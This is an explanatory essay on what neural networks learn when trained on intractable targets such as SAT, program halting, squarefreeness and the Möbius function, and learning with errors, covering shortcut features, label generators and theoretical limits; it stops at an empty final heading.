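# What neural networks learn when trained on computationally intractable targets

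## What makes a target intractable, and how can a network be trained on it?

A problem is computationally intractable when nobody has an efficient general method for solving it, or when no general method can exist at all. The best-known examples are deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true, whether a program will ever stop running, and whether a statement is true on logical grounds alone. Researchers have trained neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights, on all of these problems, and the networks often score well. But a network gives its answer after a limited amount of arithmetic and cannot be right about every case. It must have learned a different function that matches the correct answers on many inputs but not all.

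The network's target is the function that maps inputs to correct answers. An instance of the problem is a single input, such as a formula or a program.

### Three targets

The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, concerns variables that can each be true or false. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, give the standard definitions. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". The formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Take

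$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land (x \lor \lnot y),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Setting both variables to true satisfies it. Add a fourth clause, $(\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$, and each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one clause, so the longer formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone can go through four assignments by hand. A formula with 75 variables has $2^{75}$ of them, about $4 \times 10^{22}$.

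Program termination, or the halting problem, is the question of whether a given program eventually stops. A program that starts with n = 10 and keeps subtracting 2 until n equals 0 stops after five rounds. If it starts with n = 9, it passes from 1 to −1 and runs forever. Checking whether the starting number is even or odd settles these two cases, but some programs have no known test this simple. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is false.

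First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, built with "for every" and "there is". A first-order statement is valid if it is true whatever the objects are and whatever the relations mean. For example, "if one person admires everyone, then everyone has an admirer" is valid. The converse, "if everyone has an admirer, then one person admires everyone", is not valid, because it fails in a group of two people who each admire only themselves.

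### Finding answers and checking them

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how much work their hardest instances take. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube. Such an algorithm is usually called "efficient". SAT with two literals per clause (2-SAT) is in P.

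A problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a certificate, meaning evidence short enough for a checker to confirm in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate, also called a witness, is a satisfying assignment, which can be checked by substituting the values into each clause. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to fill in but only seconds to check. A problem is in coNP if every "no" instance has such a certificate.

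A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT with three literals per clause (3-SAT) is NP-complete. So is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of such problems can each be translated into the others, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

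The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, one can list every assignment and a clause it violates, but the list doubles in length with each new variable. Other proofs are often much shorter, but most theorists expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate in any format. This is the assumption NP ≠ coNP.

With program termination the gap is wider. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. It is still semi-decidable, because one can run the program, and if it stops, that settles the question. If it has not stopped after a billion steps, it may stop at the next one. A person can sometimes prove that a particular program runs forever, as with the odd starting number above, but no method produces such a proof whenever the program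 does run forever. Even the "yes" certificate is less convenient than a satisfying assignment. A record of the complete run is finite, but no computable formula limits its length in terms of the program's length. (If one did, running the program up to that limit would decide the question.)

First-order validity behaves the same way. Every valid statement has a finite proof, so a search through all proofs will eventually find it. For an invalid statement, the search may never finish, and the only counterexamples may involve infinitely many objects.

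### Is SAT really hard?

Whether P equals NP was still an open question at the start of December 2026. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in the autumn, then raised it by a point when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. On 3 December, Fortnow advised his readers not to expect one from AI soon. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists three known obstacles to a proof, theorems from 1975, 1994 and 2008 that each rule out a family of proof techniques.

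The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, holds that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm found by an internal Claude model and a proof formalized in Lean, a proof checker. The algorithm runs in $2^{o(n)}$ time, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. This bound does not guarantee polynomial time, so 3-SAT still has no known efficient algorithm.

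The discovery also doesn't help anyone solve a formula today. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input that large.

### Why a fixed network must fail somewhere

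A trained network performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations on each input. In standard architectures, the number of operations grows only polynomially with the input's length. A transformer, the design behind most language models, compares every position in the input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

No network, however large or well trained, can correctly classify every program as halting or not. For any network that attempts this, a programmer could write a program D that contains a copy of the network and applies it to D's own code. D then loops forever if the output is "halts" and stops if the output is "does not halt", so the network is wrong about D. This is Turing's argument with a network in place of the algorithm.

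For SAT, the argument rests on unproven assumptions. If a single network gave the right answer for every formula of every size, running it would be a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and P would equal NP. Ruling out a family of networks whose size grows polynomially with the size of the formula requires a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but theorists widely accept that assumption too.

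Both arguments concern all sizes at once. There are only finitely many different formulas on ten variables, so a large enough network could store all the answers. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) states that many architectures with unbounded precision can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. This result is behind the claim that neural networks can compute anything, but real networks have limited precision, and even a Turing machine cannot decide halting.

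### Hard problems with easy instances

NP-hard problems can often be solved in practice, because NP-hardness describes the worst case and the instances people meet may be very different. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a 1979 textbook which suggested that one could give up on a problem once it was shown to be NP-complete. Solvers now handle many practical instances of satisfiability and the traveling salesman problem, and he treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches.

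Random 3-SAT shows how much difficulty can vary within one problem. Each formula has a fixed number of variables N and L clauses picked at random from all possible three-literal clauses. When N is large, almost all formulas with a clause density $\alpha = L/N$ well below 4.26 are satisfiable, and almost all those with a density well above it are unsatisfiable.

A short calculation shows why some such threshold should exist. A clause on three variables rules out one of their eight combinations of values, so any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. The average number of satisfying assignments is therefore

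$$2^{N}\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha N}.$$

When α exceeds about 5.19, the average number of solutions shrinks towards zero as N grows, so nearly every large formula must be unsatisfiable. The actual threshold is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the effort of MiniSat, a conventional solver, on random formulas with 75 variables. The median number of branching decisions, the points at which the solver has to guess a value, is low at low densities, peaks near 4.26 and falls again: the easy-hard-easy pattern. With few clauses there are many solutions to stumble on. With many clauses, a wrong guess soon runs into a contradiction. Around the threshold neither kind of luck is available. (A threshold alone does not make a problem hard. Random 2-SAT has one too, at a density of 1, and stays in P.)

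Even so, a simple, fast rule can guess the answer: divide the number of clauses by the number of variables, and answer "satisfiable" if the result is below 4.26. On large random formulas whose ratio is not close to 4.26, the rule is almost always right, although it ignores what the clauses contain. It is a heuristic, a fast rule that is right on many instances and wrong on others. It relies on a statistical feature, an easily computed property that correlates with the answer without determining it.

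Clause density alone does not determine whether a formula is satisfiable. The eight clauses that cover every combination of signs on three variables cannot all be satisfied at once, so a formula with 100 variables that contains them and 92 other clauses is unsatisfiable, even though its density is only 1. A formula with the same number of variables and 1,000 random clauses, all selected to satisfy an assignment chosen in advance, is satisfiable at a density of 10.

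### Where the labels come from

Training requires only a list of instances with their correct answers, called labels, and not a way to compute the target in general. The network turns an instance into a number p between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the answer is "yes". The penalty is usually $-\log p$ when the label is "yes" and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is "no", so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over many batches. Yehuda and colleagues used 15 million labeled instances to train a fairly small network. The hard part is getting that many. The procedure that supplies them, called the label generator, can work in several ways.

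The most direct way to label training examples is to run a slow but reliable solver on instances small enough for it to finish. Zhang and colleagues used MiniSat to label 320 random formulas at each of five densities. This method takes much more computation as instances grow, and dropping the instances on which the solver takes too long removes the hardest ones.

It takes less computation to build instances whose answer is known in advance. The formula with a solution chosen beforehand is one example. Someone who multiplies known primes together also knows the product's Möbius function, a quantity that depends on its prime factors, without factoring it. One can also start from solved instances and alter them in ways that preserve the answer. Yehuda and colleagues did this for conjunctive query containment, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether one database query always returns everything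 that another returns. They labeled a small seed set of query pairs with a theorem prover and rewrote each pair into 99 more. For instance, merging two variables in the query whose results should be contained can only narrow those results, so a "yes" stays a "yes". But they also proved that, unless NP = coNP, any efficient generator of labeled instances for an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier problem.

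The obvious way to label examples of an undecidable target, such as whether a program halts, is to set a time limit. One runs each program for, say, a million steps and labels it "halts" if it has stopped and "does not halt" if it hasn't. Only the "does not halt" labels can be wrong. For example, a program that counts to a billion and then stops would get one. The labels therefore describe a different target, whether a program halts within a million steps, which is decidable.

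### What a good score leaves open

Researchers normally test a network on unseen instances from the same label generator that produced its training data. Training and test instances then follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of instance is equally likely to appear in either set. Instances from a different procedure are off-distribution, even though the target that defines their correct answers is the same.

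Yehuda and colleagues trained networks that averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 fresh query pairs from their own generator. They found this suspiciously high for such a simple design, so they built two more test sets. One contained all 537,477,120 pairs of a certain small size, and the other contained larger pairs sampled directly and labeled by a solver. Accuracy fell on both, and it fell most on the larger pairs, where "yes" and "no" were about equally common, as they had been in training. The networks had learned some property of how the generator made its pairs.

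Several of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored well on conventional measures even though they tended to call every formula satisfiable. There is no easy way to detect this from a network's weights. Fortnow remarked in 2025 that, for the most part, one can only look at a network's inputs and outputs. So when a network scores 94% on a target that it cannot have learned in full, it remains unclear which function it did learn and on which instances that function gives the wrong answer.

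## What is the best a fast predictor can do?

A network that cannot compute its target can still lower its average penalty by using whatever it can compute. Suppose it can work out one feature of each instance, such as whether a formula's clause density is above 4.26, and nothing else that bears on the answer. It then gives the same output p to every instance with the same feature value. If a fraction q of those instances have the answer "yes", the average penalty on the group is

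$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The average loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when $q/p=(1-q)/(1-p)$, or $p = q$. Training therefore pushes the output toward the probability of "yes" given the feature. If 80% of a group are "yes", the average loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.50 for an output of 0.8, 0.69 for an output of 0.5, and 0.93 for an overconfident output of 0.99.

To turn these probabilities into answers, one picks whichever answer is more likely in each group. The resulting accuracy is

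$$\sum_v w_v\max(q_v,\,1-q_v),$$

where $w_v$ is the share of instances with feature value v and $q_v$ is the share of "yes" answers among them. This sum can be close to 1 even if the network has no way of computing the target. An extra feature never lowers the best attainable accuracy, but it raises it only by splitting off a group with a different majority answer.

### A rule for squarefree numbers

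An integer is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 = 2 · 3 · 5 is squarefree and 12 = 4 · 3 is not. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(15) = +1 and μ(30) = −1. The obvious way to test whether n is squarefree or to compute μ(n) is to factor n, and nobody knows a much faster method for either.

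Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers on both targets in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*. Three quarters of integers are not multiples of 4, eight ninths are not multiples of 9, and so on for the square of each prime. Multiplying all these fractions gives $6/\pi^2\approx 0.608$, the share of integers that are squarefree. A predictor that always answers "squarefree" is therefore right 60.8% of the time.

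A network given numbers in the usual way can do much better by learning to recognize multiples of 4, 9 and 25. If it classifies everything else as squarefree, it is right about 96.7% of the time. Lowry-Duda paraphrases a remark by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that further training would probably bring the accuracy close to 100% with almost no understanding.

To block this shortcut, Lowry-Duda replaced each number with its remainders after division by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The number 25 becomes 1 (for 2), 1 (for 3), 0 (for 5) and so on, up to 25 (for 541). By the Chinese remainder theorem, the first 13 remainders are enough to determine any number up to $10^{13}$. But the remainders do not directly show whether 4 divides the number, and the only apparent way to find out is to reconstruct it.

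Lowry-Duda trained transformers with four layers and about ten million weights to classify integers as squarefree or not. The data were two million integers between 2 and $10^{13}$, with 1.8 million used for training and the rest for testing. Within 200,000 training examples, the best model classified 70.64% of the test numbers correctly, and longer training did not improve on this.

To test whether the model had learned to reconstruct the numbers, Lowry-Duda trained similar models on related tasks. They could not recover n from its first ten remainders, and they did no better than chance at saying whether n was in the lower half of the range. They also did poorly at finding the remainder after division by 4. When he then supplied the remainders for the next hundred primes, from 547 to 1223, accuracy on squarefreeness fell to chance, even though these remainders determine the number just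 as completely. Finally, a model given only the remainders for 2 and 3, which determine very little about the number, scored 70.1% on squarefreeness.

The explanation takes a few lines of arithmetic. Doubling an odd squarefree number gives an even squarefree number, and every even squarefree number arises in this way. The even ones up to some limit X therefore correspond to the odd ones up to X/2, so there are half as many of them. Two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd, although only half of all numbers are:

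$$P(\text{squarefree}\mid\text{odd})=\frac{\tfrac23\cdot 0.608}{\tfrac12}\approx 0.811,\qquad P(\text{squarefree}\mid\text{even})=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 0.608}{\tfrac12}\approx 0.405.$$

The best guess is "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. This rule is right with probability ½ · 0.811 + ½ · 0.595, or 70.3%.

The same argument works for any prime r. If r divides n, the probability that n is squarefree is 0.608 times r/(r+1), and if it does not, 0.608 times r²/(r²−1). (The general formula in Lowry-Duda's paper has 1/(r+1) for the first factor, apparently a misprint, since his own figure for even numbers requires r/(r+1).) Combining the factors for 2 and 3 gives four groups:

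| Kind of number | Share of all integers | Share that are squarefree | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 91.2% | squarefree |
| Odd, a multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 60.8% | squarefree |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 45.6% | not squarefree |
| Even, a multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 30.4% | not squarefree |

Adding the remainders on division by 3 and 5 makes the probabilities more precise but changes none of the guesses, so the accuracy stays at 70.3%. The remainder on division by 7 is the first to change a guess, because odd multiples of 3 · 5 · 7 = 105 are squarefree only 44% of the time, but just one integer in 210 is an odd multiple of 105. Lowry-Duda calculates that the remainders for the first 25 primes together allow an accuracy of 70.34%. His best model scored 70.64%, with 14,127 right answers on 20,000 numbers, but chance alone can easily move a result on that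 many numbers by 0.3 points.

The score does not show which rule the model learned. The even/odd rule would correctly classify 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the others, but the model correctly classified 78% and 59%. One rule that comes close to these figures answers "not squarefree" only for even numbers that also have an odd prime factor below 50. Almost exactly half of the remaining even numbers are squarefree, because half of them are multiples of 4, so either answer does about equally well on them. The two rules disagree on one integer in seven, but their accuracies differ by about 0.05 percentage points.

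Lowry-Duda found that other mathematicians often misread the experiment at first, looking for a way to compute μ(n) from the remainders when the model was only predicting it. Networks have also learned partial rules when trained on logic puzzles and on the Collatz sequence, a simple loop on whole numbers that nobody has proved always ends.

### Changing the inputs

The even/odd rule works because of the mix of numbers in the test. Numbers that are multiples of neither 2 nor 3 are all odd, so the rule answers "squarefree" for every one of them. It is right on 91% of them, a much better score than before, but it detects none of the exceptions, such as 25, 49 and 175. The other remainders would hardly help, because two-thirds of the multiples of 35 in this group are still squarefree.

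On a sample from the same group that is half squarefree and half not, the rule scores 50%. On numbers that are twice an odd prime, all of which are squarefree, it scores zero, although the target is the same in every case. These scores are calculated from the rule, not measured on the trained models, but any predictor that relies on the same feature will have the same weakness.

### When no partial feature helps

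On the Möbius function itself, Lowry-Duda's best model was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. The entire gain comes from detecting squarefree numbers. Answering 0 for even numbers and +1 for odd ones is right half the time. When Lowry-Duda trained and tested only on squarefree numbers, where the answer is always +1 or −1, the model did no better than chance.

The sign of μ(n) is a parity, meaning that it depends on whether a count is even or odd. Parities are the standard example of a target that partial information does not help predict. For example, suppose the answer is "yes" when a string of random bits has an odd number of ones at a hidden set S of positions. If S has three positions, knowing two of the bits leaves the answer at 50/50, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For S of any size, a feature that ignores even one position in S leaves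 q = ½ in every group.

Computing a parity is easy if S is known, and finding S from examples is not hard either. Each labeled string gives one linear equation about which positions belong to S. Gaussian elimination can solve these equations using a number of examples proportional to the string length d and about $d^3$ steps (*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, 2024).

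Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights using averages over many examples, and those averages barely depend on S. There are $2^d$ possible sets, and the parities of any two different sets agree on exactly half of all strings, so their correlation is zero. Whatever function the network computes, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to a fixed total, so each parity's share is $2^{-d}$ on average. For strings of 100 bits this is about $10^{-30}$, far smaller than the random variation between batches of examples. A network also can't find the set one position at a time, because a partly correct set predicts no better than a completely wrong one.

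The 2024 paper proves a version of this result for finite training sets. It assumes that the model handles each example separately, which rules out methods that compare examples, such as Gaussian elimination. The paper notes one exception, which is that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, can in principle solve parity in polynomial time. Parity is hard for transformers even when S contains every position, so that nothing is hidden. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favorable learning bound for this case if the model writes out intermediate steps, and a much worse one if it does not.

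### Can a network learn the sign of the Möbius function?

The parity argument needs a large family of possible targets, but there is only one Möbius function. A network that started with the right weights would already compute it. *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) avoids this problem by using a symmetry of the training method.

He represents each remainder as a point on a circle, so the remainders on division by 5, for example, are five equally spaced points. Rotating the circles turns the Möbius function μ into a shifted copy of itself. A network whose random starting weights favor no direction is equally likely to learn any of these copies, so if it can learn μ, it can learn them all. The copies take the place of the hidden parities, and the question is whether any one function can correlate noticeably with many of them.

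It could do so only if μ itself correlated with a regular wave. Harold Davenport ruled that out in 1937. He proved that for every exponent A there is a constant $C_A$ such that, for every frequency θ,

$$\left|\sum_{n<X}\mu(n)\,e^{2\pi i n\theta}\right|\le C_A\,\frac{X}{(\log X)^A}.$$

If μ followed a wave, the sum would be roughly as large as X.

Pozdnyakov derives from this a limit on fully connected networks of any depth and width. Training adds random noise to every gradient step and caps the size of the gradient. The number of steps, the cap and the inverse of the noise level may each grow no faster than some power of d, the number of primes. A network succeeds if its average squared error is at least $d^{-c}$ lower than that of always answering 0, for any fixed c. Pozdnyakov proves that for large d the probability of success is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d. If the input is instead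 the digits of n in a prime base, the probability falls even faster. He proves similar limits for kernel methods, which fit a linear model to features fixed in advance, and for algorithms that learn only from approximate correlations.

The theorems assume one of these two encodings, a method that treats rotated inputs alike, and one of these kinds of training. Pozdnyakov says these assumptions are not hard to break. For example, the theorems don't cover a transformer that learns its own representation of digits and trains by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Lowry-Duda's transformers also differ from the models the theorems cover, so their failure to learn the sign is separate evidence. Pozdnyakov still expects that no method can learn the Möbius function in any meaningful way. His results do not rule out learning which numbers are squarefree.

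In *Arithmetic Functions and Learning Theory*, Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026) prove a different kind of limit for a broad class of functions on the squarefree numbers up to R. Any algorithm guaranteed to learn every function in the class, whatever distribution the examples come from, needs a number of examples proportional to R. The Möbius function belongs to the class, but the result implies little about how hard it is to learn on its own. Functions in the class produce every possible pattern of signs on a fixed fraction of the numbers, and most of these patterns have no short description. The Möbius function has a very short one, and a program can compute it by factoring, without any examples.

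Lowry-Duda ended his paper with a challenge to train a model that tells μ(n) = +1 from μ(n) = −1 with better than 51% accuracy, using inputs computable in time polynomial in the number of digits of n. Nobody appears to have met it.

### Size and accuracy on NP-hard problems

Few theorists think factoring is NP-hard. For NP-hard problems, a more general limit links a network's size to its accuracy. Many of these problems amount to finding the shortest path through an enormous graph of states. In pancake sorting, for example, a state is the order of a stack, and each move flips some pancakes at the top. The search algorithm A* always continues from the state with the lowest total of distance so far plus estimated remaining distance. With perfect estimates, it goes straight to the goal. The estimates come from a heuristic function, and several teams have trained networks to serve as one.

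Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *The (Un)Scalability of Informed Heuristic Function Estimation in NP-Hard Search Problems* that this approach cannot scale without losing accuracy. If all costs are whole numbers and every estimate is off by less than ½, rounding makes the estimates exact, and A* solves the problem in polynomial time. Polynomial-size networks with that accuracy would therefore yield polynomial-size circuits for NP-complete problems, contrary to the assumption that rules out polynomial-size networks for SAT. So either the networks grow faster than any power of the instance size, or some of their estimates are off by at least ½.

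*The (Un)Scalability of Heuristic Approximators for NP-Hard Search Problems* (Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, cites Bruck and Goodman's 1988 theorem that polynomial-size networks cannot solve NP-hard problems unless NP = coNP.

Even an error of ½ may matter for search. The 2023 paper cites a 2008 result by Helmert and Röger that estimates with a small constant error can leave A* with exponentially many states to explore. Still, imperfect estimates can be very useful on instances of a fixed size. DeepCubeA solves Rubik's Cube while exploring fewer states than the best specialized methods, although its network tends to underestimate the number of moves left.

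Pendurkar and colleagues also searched for the smallest network that could fit 3,000 random states of a problem within the required tolerance. For pancake sorting and the traveling salesman problem, this size rose steeply up to about seven pancakes or seven cities and then fell. Error on new states kept rising, so they conclude that the networks had begun to memorize the training states. For block stacking, the size kept growing. They warn that these experiments do not test the theorem, because the training sets had a fixed size and gradient descent may miss the smallest network that would work.

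### An ideal for beliefs about undecided statements

A predictor that cannot compute the answer can at least be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the statements it assigns a probability of 80% are true. But calibration is a weak requirement. A predictor that gives every odd number an 81% chance of being squarefree and every even number a 41% chance is well calibrated, even though it looks only at the last digit. A good predictor should also use every pattern it has time to find.

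Standard probability theory provides no way to do this, because it allows no uncertainty about the results of calculations. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so under the theory anyone certain of those rules must also be certain of the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a standard for predictors with limited time. It describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price can serve as a probability. Each day the market sets new prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that choose their trades for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without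 bound. These possible gains and losses come from valuing the trader's shares in every way consistent with the statements proved so far. A market that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor, and the paper gives an algorithm that produces one for any theorem prover.

Many good properties follow from this condition. Suppose a simple program lists theorems that are easy to write down but take longer and longer to prove. If the market kept pricing them below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least five cents of profit and start again. This would exploit the market, so the prices must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. Similarly, if a program lists other programs that all halt, the prices of the claims that they halt approach $1. If none of them halt, the prices of claims that they halt within a very long time at least approach $0.

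When there is no pattern to find, the price settles at the overall frequency. If very late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays there until the prover has had time to work out the digit.

The market's calibration is also guaranteed only under certain conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements in which one unpredictable digit decides whether the next ten are true, another decides the next hundred, and another the next thousand. The right price for each statement is 50 cents, but after a long run of true statements, the past prices look far too low. The prices are guaranteed to match the share of true statements in the long run if that share approaches a fixed value, or if the statements are spaced far enough apart for the market to learn whether the earlier ones were true before it prices the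 next.

"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the limit, and it may take an extremely long time to approach them. But it is a useful standard for trained networks. A trader has enough time to run Gaussian elimination, so a logical inductor could not go on mispricing statements about a hidden parity forever. A network trained by gradient descent can fail to learn the same pattern no matter how many examples it is trained on.

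## How does the source of the labels shape what is learned?

A network trained on labeled examples can learn only the patterns in those examples, which depend on the label generator. Yehuda and colleagues proved that, unless NP = coNP, any fast generator for an NP-hard problem is limited in what it can produce.

### Why a fast generator must leave instances out

The theorem covers any randomized procedure that takes a size n and outputs an instance of that size with its correct label, in time polynomial in n. If the problem is NP-hard, no such procedure can produce every instance, and telling "yes" from "no" among the instances it does produce is not NP-hard.

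If a polynomial-time generator that never mislabels SAT formulas outputs one labeled "unsatisfiable", a record of its coin flips can prove that the label is right. Anyone who doubts the label can rerun the generator with the same flips and see that it produces the same formula and label. The rerun takes polynomial time, and the record is short because the generator can make only polynomially many flips in that time.

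The record is therefore a certificate of unsatisfiability. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, each would have a short certificate, which would put SAT in coNP. Because every problem in NP reduces to SAT, NP would then equal coNP. So unless the two classes are equal, there are unsatisfiable formulas the generator cannot produce. This holds even though nobody keeps the record or could reconstruct it from the formula, because the definition of coNP only requires that certificates exist.

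The coin flips that generate a formula certify its label, whether the answer is yes or no. Classifying the generated formulas is therefore in both NP and coNP, and no problem in both classes can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

The generator must miss infinitely many formulas, since a programmer could add any finite list of them by hand. But the theorem does not give their share of all formulas, or how much easier the problem is without them. It can be far easier, as Yehuda and colleagues show with the Facebook problem from earlier, finding k points in a graph that are all joined to one another. If the generator produces only graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, the problem is in P, because no such graph contains five points that are all joined.

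The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, so it does not cover labels from a time limit, such as "does not halt".

### How rewriting can give the answer away

In the database experiment, each query is a list of conditions on the rows of a database. The answer for a pair of queries, p and q, is "yes" if q always returns everything that p returns.

Yehuda and colleagues balanced their seed pairs so that "yes" and "no" pairs had the same number of conditions and the same ratio of conditions to variables. The program then rewrote each pair 99 times, which upset this balance. In a "yes" pair, it could make p stricter by adding conditions or merging variables, or make q looser by deleting conditions or splitting variables. In a "no" pair, it could make p looser or q stricter. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so the differences could build up.

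A network could therefore score well by comparing how strict the two queries look, without determining whether one contains the other. Yehuda and colleagues do not identify what property their networks used, but relative strictness fits their results. Accuracy was lowest on the larger, directly sampled pairs, where "yes" and "no" pairs are equally strict by design. The score on the set of all small pairs is less informative, because always answering "no" would be right more than 90% of the time.

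### Easier does not have to mean easy

Some problems in both NP and coNP appear to be very hard. One example is deciding whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit, which is in both classes because the list of the number's prime factors certifies either answer. A computer can quickly find two 1,000-bit primes and multiply them, but no published method recovers them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A generator that starts with the primes can therefore quickly supply correct labels for instances that nobody else can solve.

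Cryptographers rely on another problem of this kind, learning with errors (LWE), for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The secret is a list **s** of n whole numbers. Each sample consists of a random list **a**, with entries from 0 to q − 1, and the number

$$b=\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf s+e \pmod q.$$

Here **a** · **s** means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, e is a small random error, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The task is to find the secret **s** from many samples, and the errors prevent Gaussian elimination from doing this. The hidden parity problem is the case where q is 2, the entries of **s** are zeros and ones, and there are no errors.

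In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict b from **a** for a fixed secret **s**. Anyone who knows **s** can easily compute the target, so the only difficulty is learning it. Without the remainder step, the task would be ordinary linear regression.

With the remainder step, the models learned only small cases. For n = 1, they learned the target for q up to about four million. Their accuracy rose in steps, which suggested that they first learned the products that wrap around q the fewest times. For n = 2, accuracy passed 90% for q up to 967 but was only 30% at q = 1,471, and for larger n no model learned at all. Secrets made only of zeros and ones were easier, but accuracy was still high only up to n = 8.

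Even a poor predictor can reveal the secret. Suppose one entry of **a** is a large number K and the rest are zero. Then b should be close to K if the matching bit of the secret is 1, and close to 0 if it is 0. Running the model on n such inputs, one for each bit, gives a guess at the whole secret. An attacker can check the guess by using it to predict b in real samples. In a typical setup with q = 251, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 3 if the guess is right and 72.5 if it is wrong. Wenger and colleagues recovered secrets with three ones among 128 bits this way, often soon after the model began to learn.

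These secrets are weak because there are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions. A program could try them all quickly, while the attack took 46 hours. Wenger and colleagues do not claim that their attack is faster than existing ones.

Their experiments also suggest what limits the models. If the secret has h ones, **a** · **s** is a sum of h random numbers below q. The chance that this sum stays below q is about 1/h!, which is one in six for three ones and one in 24 for four. Otherwise it wraps around. To test whether wrapping was the obstacle, they drew the entries of **a** from a smaller range. With entries below 0.4q, they recovered a secret with 14 ones among 50 bits, compared with four ones for the full range. (Sums of 14 such numbers still exceed q, but they cluster around 2.8q, so nearly all of them wrap two or three times.)

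Later versions of the attack address the same obstacle, starting with lattice reduction, a classical technique that combines samples into new ones with smaller entries. *NoMod* (2025), which presents a different attack, calls this step the core innovation of the second version, SALSA PICANTE. The third version, *SALSA VERDE* (2023), recovered 256-bit secrets containing 33 ones. It attributes its results at small q to the share of samples that do not wrap around the modulus.

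Lattice reduction leaves some entries at almost full size. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* that earlier attacks could handle secrets with at most three ones in those positions, which is close to the original limit. They recovered denser secrets by using larger training sets and repeating examples.

So a large supply of correct labels for a hard problem does not make a network learn the hard part. These networks did best where the target was close to linear, and much of the progress came from changing the data so that the target was close to linear on more of it.

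### Slow solvers and checkers

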